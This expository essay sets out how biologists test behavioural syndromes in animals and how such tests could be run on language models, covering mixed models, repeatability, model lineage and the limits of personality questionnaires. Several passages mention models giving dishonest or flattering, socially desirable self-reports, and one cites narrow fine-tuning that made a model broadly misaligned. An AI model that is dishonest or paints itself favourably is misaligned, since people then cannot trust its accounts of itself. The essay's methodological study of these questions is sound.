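A direct way to test whether behaviours share a cause is to change the suspected cause and see which behaviours change. Ellen Ketterson and Val Nolan did this with dark-eyed juncos, a North American songbird, by giving males implants that kept testosterone near its early-spring peak for longer than usual. Males with implants sang more, ranged over larger areas and attracted females more successfully. They also brought less food to their young and were less likely to survive.

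In normal males, limited time alone could explain a trade-off between singing and feeding the young. The implants show that one hormone can shift both, along with traits that seem unrelated to song. Dochtermann and Dingemanse cite similar experiments on fence lizards and side-blotched lizards, in which changing hormone levels had large effects on behaviour and appearance.

A testosterone implant can't show where the natural differences between animals come from. Testosterone might increase song and reduce parental care in every male junco, while the lasting differences between untreated males depend mostly on something else, such as the quality of their territories. To connect the experiment to a syndrome, a biologist would also have to show that untreated males have lasting differences in testosterone, or in their response to it, and that these differences predict both behaviours.

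### Breeding for one trait: the Russian foxes

In selective breeding, people choose animals for a behaviour without specifying its cause. The most famous case began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to study domestication as it happened. He used silver foxes, although he was especially interested in how wolves became dogs, according to *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018). He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from those that showed the least fear when somebody put a hand into the cage.

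Within about ten generations there were foxes that craved human attention. Some also had floppy ears, turned-up tails or white patches, traits that Darwin had noticed in domestic animals. In the usual telling, Belyaev selected wild foxes for tameness alone and got the whole *domestication syndrome* with it. That would be a spectacular correlated response. (This syndrome includes physical traits, so it is broader than a behavioural syndrome.)

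Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute most of this. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had kept since the late 1800s. Photographs and records show friendly foxes there decades before Belyaev began. Some had white spots, which the breeders had deliberately selected for, and occasionally one had floppy ears. Belyaev said his founding foxes came from fur farms, though he also called the unselected foxes "wild controls".

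Lord and colleagues found no trait that met all three of their requirements for being part of the syndrome. The trait must appear or quickly become more common when selection for tameness starts, be more common in the selected population than in the unselected one, and be more common among the tamer individuals within the selected population.

White patches occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. The famous floppy ears hardly differed in frequency. Ears that were slow to stand up occurred in 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether any of these traits was more common in the tamer foxes. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and reduced fear did not map to the same place in the genome.

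The foxes' Canadian origin does not rule out a genetic link between white spots and tameness. Selection works on existing variation, so the spots could have been present for decades and still have become more common because of such a link. The missing data on individuals are a bigger problem, because a difference between two groups of foxes does not show that the traits are correlated among individual foxes.

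White patches may also have become more common by chance. The foxes had passed through at least three bottlenecks, in which a few animals founded a new population, and gene versions can become common by luck in small populations. With only one selected and one unselected population to compare, even a difference of 12% against 1% might be an accident. If several tame lines were bred separately and white patches became more common in all of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

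Several biologists objected. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but argue that the three requirements are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. They would define the syndrome by the shared traits alone, whatever caused them. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the evidence is weak even under that definition. Smaller brains are a standard example of a shared trait, but one supporting comparison used Przewalski's horses as the wild group, and these turned out to descend from early domestic horses. Zeder also sent a letter, as did Trut and colleagues. Lyudmila Trut has led the fox experiment since Belyaev. *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020) still describes the syndrome as a hypothesis in need of evidence.

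Much of this argument is about a definition. Even if Wright and colleagues are right that domestic animals tend to look alike, it doesn't follow that selecting for tameness causes the resemblance. A claim about correlated responses should be judged by the stricter requirements.

About 16% of the selected foxes had a longer breeding season. A simpler explanation for this may be that reduced fear changed the breeding season directly, without any gene that affects both. Chronic stress suppresses reproduction in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that a fox that became more fearful with age stopped doing so.

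### Packages that come and go

Even a clear syndrome may not last an animal's lifetime. Wuerz and Krüger (2015), in *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, tested the same birds twice at each of three ages: around two months, three to four months (young adulthood), and one year. They measured fearlessness, exploration, activity, aggression towards a mirror, and boldness towards a new object.

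Only the young adults showed a syndrome. More active birds were more aggressive (r = 0.49), and willingness to approach the new object was lower in more active birds (r = −0.56) and in more aggressive birds (r = −0.57). This is the reverse of the link between boldness and aggression in sticklebacks.

The correlation between aggression and boldness seems to have changed with age. It was 0.11 in the youngest birds, −0.57 in young adults and 0.23 at one year, and the interval for young adults doesn't overlap with either of the others. That overlap matters because a correlation can be statistically clear at one age and unclear at another without having changed. Some individual traits lasted well, such as fearlessness, which had a repeatability of 0.52 across all six rounds of testing.

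But it is doubtful that the young adults had a syndrome in the strict sense. Their repeatability was only 0.16 for boldness and 0.29 for aggression, and neither was clearly above zero. By the equation for raw correlations, lasting differences could then contribute at most √(0.16 × 0.29), or 0.22, to a correlation between single scores. Averaging each bird's two scores would raise the limit to about 0.35. The observed correlation was stronger than that, so unless the repeatabilities are badly underestimated, much of it came from temporary variation.

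The correlations in young adults also appeared only in females. *Activity‐aggression behavioural syndromes exist in males but not in females* reports the opposite pattern in the field cricket *Teleogryllus emma*. Pooling the sexes can hide such a difference, or make a syndrome found in one sex appear to be shared by both.

A month in cloudy water may be enough to weaken a behavioural syndrome in zebrafish. In *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, Singh and Bhat kept wild-caught adults in either clear or cloudy water for a month, then tested all of them in both. A negative among-individual correlation between activity and boldness appeared only in the fish kept in clear water (interval −0.72 to −0.07).

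Singh and Bhat appear to have scored boldness as the time a fish took to emerge, so a high score means a shy fish. If so, the negative correlation between activity and boldness scores means that more active fish were bolder, as in many other species. Likewise, the positive within-individual correlation between aggression and "boldness" in murky water would mean that a fish tended to be more aggressive on occasions when it was slower to emerge.

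The month in murky water also seems to have made the fish less consistent. Across tests in clear and murky water, the repeatability of boldness was 0.75 for fish kept in clear water and 0.36 for fish kept in murky water. Lower repeatability by itself makes a syndrome harder to detect, so the syndrome may still have been there. The fish were already adults and did not breed during the month, so genetic change can't explain the difference between the groups.

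### What else can cause a package

Han and Dingemanse point out that an animal's early life, as well as its genes, can permanently affect several behaviours. They suggest diet as an example. If animals that grow up short of protein become both bolder and more aggressive, a population with unequal access to protein will have a syndrome even if its members are genetically identical. The syndrome would disappear if they all grew up on the same diet.

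*How the cascading effects of a single behavioral trait can generate personality* suggests that one behaviour may also produce the others through its consequences. An animal that avoids company, for example, has fewer chances to copy others and may have to explore for itself. Sociability and exploration would then be correlated even if the animals had at first differed only in sociability. An experimenter who made an animal more sociable would also change how much it explored, but changing its exploration need not affect its sociability.

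A correlation among untreated animals looks the same in all these cases, so finding the cause takes a separate experiment. Such experiments have limits, because an implant can reveal a shared cause that contributes little to the natural differences, and breeding can change a second trait by chance. The same problems arise with language models, where the nearest equivalents to implants and breeding are steering a model's internal activity and training it further on one behaviour.

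Whether a claim about behaviour holds also depends on which animals it describes and how they live. Bold sticklebacks are aggressive in some ponds but not in others, so a biologist who has tested only fish from a pond full of predators has no good grounds for predicting how fish in a safe pond will behave.

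## How would the test be run on language models?

Anyone testing language models must first decide whether an individual is a set of weights, a set of weights with a particular system prompt, or a single conversation. Biologists studying fish don't face this choice because each fish is an individual.

Philosophers face a related problem when they ask what, if anything, in these systems could have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. The model itself is an abstract function that many machines can run at once. A *physical instance* is the hardware running it, but one chip can serve many conversations, and successive messages in one conversation can go to different data centres. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the virtual instance and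 two others based on personas. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers also holds that the thing we talk to is tied to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model as a candidate partly because the same weights behave too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character.

Researchers running a syndrome test would measure how much the behaviour of the same weights varies between contexts. They would also have to choose what counts as an individual, which must be something they can measure repeatedly on both behaviours. The choice depends on what they want to predict. Someone choosing between two chatbots needs to know how models differ when each has its usual system prompt, while a company writing its own system prompt needs to know how the personas of one model differ. Asking the model what it is won't settle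 the choice, because researchers can change its answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies five self-conceptions, in which a model's "I" refers to its weights, the running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences.

The choice of individual can reverse the result. Suppose researchers test three models with three personas each, and score every combination from 0 to 10 for deference and dishonesty. In these invented data, each cell gives deference first and dishonesty second.

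| | Clerk | Tutor | Salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Model B | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Model C | 8, 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 8 |

Model C is on average more deferential than model A and also more dishonest, perhaps because its developer was careless about both traits. Across models, the correlation between deference and dishonesty is 1. But within each model, the salesman persona is less deferential than the clerk and more dishonest, so the correlation across personas is −1. Pooling all nine combinations of model and persona gives 0.6, which is wrong both across models and within them.

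The opposite pattern is just as possible. Flatterers in the pretraining text may often be liars, which would make a model's more deferential personas less honest. If developers adjust the two traits independently, however, the traits would not be correlated across models. The claim that deference and dishonesty go together in language models is therefore incomplete without "across models" or "across the personas of this model".

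### The mixed model

The mixed model for animals carries over with a few extra terms. For model m with persona p in context c, the score on repeated sample s is

y_mpcs = μ + M_m + P_p + (MP)_mp + C_c + (MC)_mc + e_mpcs.

A context here is a test situation, such as a user insisting that a correct sum is wrong. As with the fish, μ is the overall average, and each of the other terms has its own variance.

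| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| M_m | The model's lasting departure from the average model |
| P_p | The shift that a persona causes in models generally |
| (MP)_mp | How far this model's version of the persona differs from the usual one |
| C_c | How strongly the context brings out the behaviour in models generally |
| (MC)_mc | This model's particular reaction to this context |
| e_mpcs | Whatever is left over, mainly the randomness of sampling |

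When researchers fit deference and dishonesty together, they estimate a separate correlation between the two for each term. The correlation between M for deference and M for dishonesty is the syndrome across models. To look for a syndrome across the personas of one model, researchers would fit only that model's data, and the differences between its personas would replace M. If every model runs only with its default prompt, the persona terms merge into M, and each individual is a model with its default prompt.

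Researchers also have to decide whether to adjust for known influences such as a model's size. If larger models are both less deferential and more honest, the two traits will correlate across models of different sizes, but the correlation may vanish among models of the same size. The unadjusted correlation is useful to someone choosing among existing models, while someone looking for a mechanism behind both traits should probably adjust.

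As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this full test on language models by repeatedly measuring two or more behaviours and estimating the correlation between the M's. *From Aphids to Algorithms* (2025), a letter arguing that AI deserves behavioural study, asserts that language models already show "consistent behavioral syndromes". Its case study is a single pattern, "I wash my pajamas at 40°C", which, however consistent, is at most evidence of repeatability.

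*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) probably comes closest to the full test. Ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or moral each word is. The models rated every word five times, giving 74.9 million ratings in total. Kriegmair and Wulff then split the variance much as in the equation above, with words as the contexts. Agreement between models about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance. Another 16.9% came from particular models' reactions to particular words, the equivalent of (MC). This share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems.

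Kriegmair and Wulff call their equivalent of M "bias", because a model that rates everything highly may just tend to pick high numbers. That name is sensible for ratings, but for deference recorded in conversations, M would be the trait itself. They also fitted each scale separately, so they didn't estimate the correlation between the M's. They did find that a model's unusual ratings of particular words on one scale help to predict its unusual ratings on the others, but this doesn't show whether models with a high average on one scale have a high average on another.

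Other studies have used parts of the method for different purposes. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) uses a mixed model with terms for language model, temperature and prompt to test whether questionnaire scores differ before and after post-training. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to records of what AI agents do, which is different from separating lasting from passing variation in two chosen traits.

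### More samples or more contexts?

Fish get tired and learn, so biologists have to stop after a few tests. A language model with fixed weights can start afresh a thousand times. But this only removes one source of error. With one persona, if researchers average a model's score over n_c contexts with n_s samples in each, the error variance of the average is

V_MC / n_c + V_e / (n_c × n_s).

Extra samples shrink only the second part. Suppose that V_M = 1, V_MC = 1 and V_e = 2. With five contexts and 1,000 samples in each, lasting differences between models make up 83% of the variance in their averages. With 100 contexts and one sample in each, they make up 97%. So 100 answers from varied contexts are better than 5,000 from five contexts, because resampling the same five doesn't show how a model would react to others.

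Repeated answers can't stand in for more models, either. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that if researchers count answers from one model as if they came from separate participants, they inflate the sample size and get confidence intervals that are too narrow. (Peereboom and colleagues' 401 sets of answers per model were fine for checking a questionnaire, but they would count as one individual here.)

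*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by economists, psychologists and computer scientists, recommends testing each behaviour with many paraphrases and formats and reporting how much the result varies. It also points out that a company can change a model without changing its name or telling anyone, so a researcher who tests deference in March and honesty in May may be correlating the traits of two different models. Recording exact version names helps, and open-weight models avoid the problem because their weights stay fixed.

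### Is model behaviour repeatable?

The test is worth running only if models have lasting differences to correlate. The least encouraging evidence comes from *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues. They gave models two standard human questionnaires, with 71 questions in total. One covers the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, and the other covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They repeated the questionnaires with 250 different question orders, and separately with 100 paraphrases of each question. In most experiments they set the temperature to 0.

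Reordering the questions changed the answers. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the answers to a typical question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions to suit an AI didn't reduce the variation, and having models reason before answering mostly increased it. Larger models gave more consistent answers, although only four of the 23 models in the size comparisons had more than 50 billion parameters. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for "genuine behavioral consistency".

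That conclusion goes further than the data. A standard deviation of 0.3 measures variation within a model, but repeatability (R) also depends on how much models differ from each other. If models' lasting levels also have a standard deviation of 0.3, R = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, which would be high for an animal. If the standard deviation between models is only 0.1, R is 0.1. The 0.3 figure also applies to single questions, whereas a trait score averages about nine. If reordering shifted each answer independently, the standard deviation of the trait score would be around 0.1. It may be larger, because one change of order can push several answers the same way.

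Averages seem to be much steadier than single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports on 50 models that answered some questions twice. When three questions were repeated with identical prompts, the models gave the same answer 70.5% of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. For another 35 questions, which each appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average scores correlated at 0.915. Because the questions were the same both times, this correlation doesn't show that the models would keep their rank order on new ones.

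Tosato and colleagues also found that, in the default assistant persona, larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and all three dark traits. This matters for syndromes because if size shifts all eight traits, they will correlate across any sample that mixes small and large models, whether or not they correlate among models of similar size.

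Repeatability within a conversation can be tested separately. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) started conversations with questions and prewritten answers that were harmful or untruthful to varying degrees, then measured the model's own answers to further questions. They call a trait *stationary* if the earlier answers make no difference, and *reflective* if the model mirrors them.

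Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4's harmfulness stayed roughly the same after harmful answers, while davinci, an older OpenAI model, became more harmful. Ten earlier answers didn't change any model's average truthfulness much, but GPT-4 became less consistent if those answers were untruthful. When more untruthful answers were added, GPT-4 began to mirror them and the weaker models did not. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. These models are now several generations old, so the details may not apply to newer ones, but if the explanation is right, greater capability could make a trait less stable.

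Reflective traits are a serious problem for treating each conversation as an individual. If some conversations begin with a rude, lying assistant and others with a polite, honest one, a model that mirrors the opening will continue in the same manner. Rudeness and dishonesty will then be repeatable within conversations and correlated across them, but this apparent syndrome will come entirely from the openings the researchers used.

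In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) studied whether an AI agent behaves alike on different tasks. They analysed 9,191 attempts by six coding agents to fix real or realistic software problems. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as the number of steps, the share of errors and how much of the attempt went on editing files. They then trained a program to predict success from these features, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each attempt. An agent's consistency score is the average similarity of these contributions between pairs of its attempts. It is 1 if the pattern is always the same and around 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

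Across different tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.77. Three agents built on Llama models scored between 0.07 and 0.09 across tasks, but between 0.31 and 0.35 on repeated attempts at the same task. The Llama agents seem to have a large (MC) in the mixed model, because their habits are fairly reproducible on each task but don't carry over to others.

I would not put much weight on the size of the gap between the Llama agents and the others.

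All three Llama agents ran inside the same scaffold (the software that lets a model search and edit files), which may account for some of the gap. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the raw features instead of the contributions, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap disappeared. The score also isn't a repeatability (R), because it doesn't compare agents with each other. If all six agents worked exactly the same way, each could score close to 1, but R would be zero.

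Personas of one model can be about as repeatable as animals. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) takes three writing samples from each of many personas and calculates repeatability (R) for several features of the language. Average R was 0.51 for the most consistent model, Qwen3-4B, and 0.17 for the least consistent, MiniMax-M2-Her. These features measure writing style, so researchers would still have to estimate R separately for deference or honesty. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies the same split of variance to simulated survey respondents, one question at a time.

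### How many models does the test need?

Even with perfect measurements of every model, a correlation across a small number of models is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. For r = 0.3, z is 0.31. With 25 models the standard error is 0.21, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.11 to 0.73. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of −0.11 to 0.62. The truth could be a strong syndrome or none at all.

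The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of models. Power is the chance of getting a statistically significant result if the true correlation is 0.3.

| Independent models | 95% interval if the observed r is 0.3 | Power if the true r is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 to 0.78 | 13% |
| 17 | −0.21 to 0.68 | 21% |
| 25 | −0.11 to 0.62 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 56% |
| 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 | 80% |

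Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with the conventional 80% power takes about 85 models. With 25 models, the true correlation would have to be at least about 0.54 to give the same power. An observed correlation across 25 models must reach about 0.40 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.3, any study of that size that detects the syndrome will overestimate the correlation.

Twenty-five models is a realistic sample. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 300 questions to 25 models from 17 families, 30 times each. The resulting 225,000 answers could give very precise averages for each model, but the sample size for a correlation between two traits across models is still 25 at most.

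### Models with common ancestors

It is probably less than 25, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent. Many models are fine-tuned from the same base model (the network that comes out of pretraining) or come from one company that reuses its data and methods. If a base model happens to be both deferential and dishonest, ten models fine-tuned from it may be too, and together they would be little more evidence of a link between the traits than one model.

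Related models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would give about 13%. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies.

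Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much such agreement costs. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of independent votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. This gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

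We can't apply that figure directly to syndromes. Kohli's correlation is between models' errors on the same questions, and models can miss the same questions without resembling each other in deference or honesty. For a correlation between two traits, what matters is how strongly *both* traits run in families. If n models come in families of k, and relatives correlate at ρ1 on one trait and ρ2 on the other, a rough equivalent is

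n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ1 × ρ2).

In an invented example with ρ1 = ρ2 = 0.7, 100 models in ten families of ten are equivalent to about 18 independent models, which brings the power back down to just over 20%.

Biologists comparing species and linguists comparing languages have the same difficulty, because close relatives resemble each other through common descent. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how linguists measure *phylogenetic signal*, the degree to which relatives resemble each other in a trait. If a trait shows no phylogenetic signal, shared ancestry is less of a worry.

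A simple correction is to add a term for family to the mixed model. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), this captures only part of the problem in languages, because it ignores the structure inside each family. *Phylogenetic comparative methods* use the whole family tree instead. In the mixed model, the M's of two relatives would no longer be independent. Their covariance would be

cov(M_i, M_j) = V_M × A_ij,

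where A_ij is the share of their history that the two have in common, from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for a model and itself.

A related method compares models that come from the same base. For example, one model might be 2 points more deferential and 1 point more dishonest than another from the same base. Whatever both inherited from the base cancels out in the difference. Each pair from a different base gives another comparison. If the more deferential model in a pair is usually also the more dishonest one, the correlation can't be due to the base models. The drawback is that twenty models in ten pairs yield only ten such comparisons, though a full analysis would get a few more from deeper in the family tree.

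The test requires a family tree, which is often missing for language models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer the order of fine-tuning, assuming that every model has one parent and that no intermediate model is missing. Names and architectures are unreliable guides to ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the same Llama-7B architecture and finds that they belong to six unrelated groups. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models.

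A model can also descend from another without inheriting its weights. In *distillation*, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that students keep recognisable traces of their teachers, even when the developers had no access to the teacher's weights. A model can have several teachers, in which case its ancestry doesn't form a tree.

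When records are missing, researchers can infer kinship from what models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics, treating the opening of a text as a gene and each model's continuation as a variant of that gene. Using 128 openings and 32 continuations of each, they estimated how closely pairs of models are related and built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models. The trees mostly matched the known relationships. Such a tree might also reveal distillation. But strong models from different companies also make similar mistakes, so similar output can come from convergence as well as ancestry.

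Branch lengths are another difficulty. Biologists often assume that traits drift gradually, so a longer separation allows more change. But fine-tuning can change a model's traits substantially over a short branch. *AI Behavioral Science* cites a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on one narrow task and its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned.

Yax and colleagues also used a check that needs no branch lengths. They tested their predictions of benchmark scores on one family at a time, after fitting them to all the others. A researcher could do the same with a syndrome, for example by estimating the relationship between deference and honesty without the Llama family and then checking whether it holds among Llama models.

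There may not be 85 unrelated language models worth testing. Researchers could instead make their own by giving many copies of one base model different, randomly chosen post-training. They could make as many models as they could afford to train, and they would know how the models were related. The resulting correlation would describe models derived from that base, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other bases to find out whether it holds more widely.

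## Do models' answers to personality questionnaires show trait packages?

Much of the research on traits in language models relies on personality questionnaires, because they give scores on many traits for very little work. A personality questionnaire, or *inventory*, is a list of statements such as "I am the life of the party". The respondent rates each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score for a trait is the average rating of the statements about it. Some statements are *reverse-keyed*, which means that agreeing with them lowers the score, as agreeing with "I am introverted" does for extraversion. Researchers replace a rating of x on these statements with 6 − x before averaging.

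Statements and rating scales are text, so researchers can give a model the same test. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built each prompt from a short self-description for the model to adopt (such as "I like to remodel homes"), a statement to rate, and the possible ratings. They took the rating to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than having it write one. Every statement had its own prompt, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

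Combining 50 self-descriptions, five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of listing the ratings gave 1,250 combinations per model. The model rated 419 statements under each combination, and each set of ratings counted as one respondent. Any correlation between traits in these data is therefore across the prompts and personas of one model, not across models.

### Looking for packages in the answers

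The usual tool is *factor analysis*, which summarises the correlations among many statements by a few underlying dimensions, or factors. For respondent i and statement j, with all ratings standardised, it assumes that

x_ij = λ_j1 f_i1 + λ_j2 f_i2 + … + u_ij.

Here f_i1 is the respondent's level on the first factor, and u_ij is everything specific to the statement. The *loading* λ_j1 measures how strongly the statement reflects the first factor. Two statements that each load 0.7 on the same factor and no other should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they load 0.7 on different factors, they should correlate at 0.49 times the correlation between those factors. Factor analysis starts with the observed correlations and finds loadings that would produce them.

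In people, a good questionnaire for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) yields five factors, and each statement loads strongly on only one. A trait package can appear as a correlation between two factors, which is the closest equivalent here to a behavioural syndrome. It can also appear as a single factor that covers several supposedly separate traits, but this is harder to interpret because the questionnaire may just have measured one thing several times.

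Researchers often report how reliable a questionnaire is, usually with *Cronbach's alpha*. For k statements with an average correlation of r̄ between them,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

With r̄ = 0.3, ten statements give an alpha of 0.81 and thirty give 0.93, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when the correlations are modest. Alpha also doesn't depend on why the answers correlate. If post-training has taught a model to describe itself as concise, it will agree with thirty versions of "I give short answers", and alpha will be high even if its actual answers are pages long. Peereboom and colleagues define reliability as how precisely a questionnaire measures *some* trait, whatever it is. For the questionnaire to be valid, the intended trait must exist and must cause the answers.

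### The favourable evidence

Serapio-García and colleagues looked beyond reliability. They tested 18 models, all now several generations old, on two Big Five questionnaires with 300 and 44 statements. If the answers reflect traits, extraversion on one questionnaire should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and less strongly with agreeableness. They report the average correlation for matching traits and how far it exceeds, on average, the correlations for different traits (ignoring signs). Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the average correlation for different traits, shown in the last column below.

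| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (before post-training) | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Models without post-training failed the test, and larger post-trained models generally did better than smaller ones. This is decent evidence that a post-trained model's answers follow a pattern that carries over from one questionnaire to another.

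The last column gives more direct evidence about packages. Traits that should be separate correlate at around 0.4 or more, whereas the Big Five are only weakly related in people. So traits do form packages across these models' personas, and the packages seem to be stronger than human ones.

Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, found a similar exaggeration. They gave 14 models the answers of 272 people to one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The correlations between scales in the predicted answers followed the human pattern but were too strong, even after a correction for measurement error. A model can learn which traits go together from text by and about people, and use this to fill in the rest of a persona. A trait package that appears across personas may therefore reflect what the model has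 learned about people, and be little evidence of its own dispositions.

Serapio-García and colleagues also found that, in the larger models, more agreeable personas scored lower on aggression, as agreeable people do. But the aggression score came from another questionnaire that the same persona answered in the same way, so some of the correlation may come from the shared method of measurement (common-method variance).

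In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers of six open-weight models before and after post-training. After post-training, the models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five answers varied about 40% less from one run to the next.

The links between traits also became stronger after post-training. Before it, only conscientiousness and agreeableness clearly predicted a model's score for self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). Afterwards, all five traits did, mostly in the same direction as in people. Extraversion had the largest coefficient, but human studies disagree about whether it is linked to self-regulation.

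This is weaker evidence for a syndrome than it looks. The analysis seems to pool 27 sets of answers from each of the six models, so its raw correlation mixes lasting differences between models with the effects of prompts and temperature. Six models are far too few to estimate the part of the correlation due to lasting differences.

### Agreeing with everything, and looking good

If some models agree with any statement more readily than others, unrelated traits can look like a package. Suppose that two traits are uncorrelated across models and each has a variance of 1. If differences in the tendency to agree add a variance of 0.5 to both scores, the scores will correlate at 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, which is higher than the average published correlation between animal behaviours.

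Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this tendency. After flipping the reverse-keyed ratings, they subtracted the average score on reverse-keyed statements from the average on ordinary ones. The result should be about zero for a consistent respondent and 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything. It averaged close to zero in a sample of about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These models agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

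Reverse-keying half of the statements for each trait is a fairly good remedy. A tendency to agree then raises the score on half of the statements and lowers it on the other half, so its effect roughly cancels out.

The remedy does not correct for *socially desirable responding*, which is choosing answers that make the respondent look good. A model that does this will agree that it keeps its promises and disagree that it breaks them, and both answers raise its score. If models differ in how strongly they do this, their scores on all desirable traits will correlate. The pattern Han and colleagues found after post-training looks a lot like this.

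Contreras cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues in which a model's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations as it responded to more statements. The shift was larger in more capable models. Forced-choice questionnaires, which make the respondent choose between statements instead of rating each one, have only partly reduced this bias.

Models may also have seen the questionnaires in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised the statements in several popular inventories, could score the answers, and could choose answers to reach a given score. Most of the models showed signs of earlier exposure to the inventories. A model that can identify which answers count as agreeable can easily produce an agreeable profile.

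### Does the human structure reappear?

If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, its statements should form the same factors in both. Psychologists require a similar property, *measurement invariance*, before they compare two groups of people. It means that respondents with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

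Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. In human answers, the statements group into five clear blocks, but they didn't in any of the models' answers. Ordinary and reverse-keyed statements about one trait should load in opposite directions, but only GPT-4 showed any sign of this. This contradicts Serapio-García and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the total scores for a trait can agree between two questionnaires even when the individual statements don't group cleanly.

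Peereboom and colleagues compared repeated answers from GPT models with those of 365 people. They used an inventory of six traits, including honesty-humility, and a scale of "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. The human answers gave roughly the expected factors on the six-trait inventory. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed statements, which had their wording in common rather than a trait. The answers to the dark scale weren't suitable for factor analysis, and a newer version of GPT-4 gave some statements the same rating every time, which made any factor analysis impossible.

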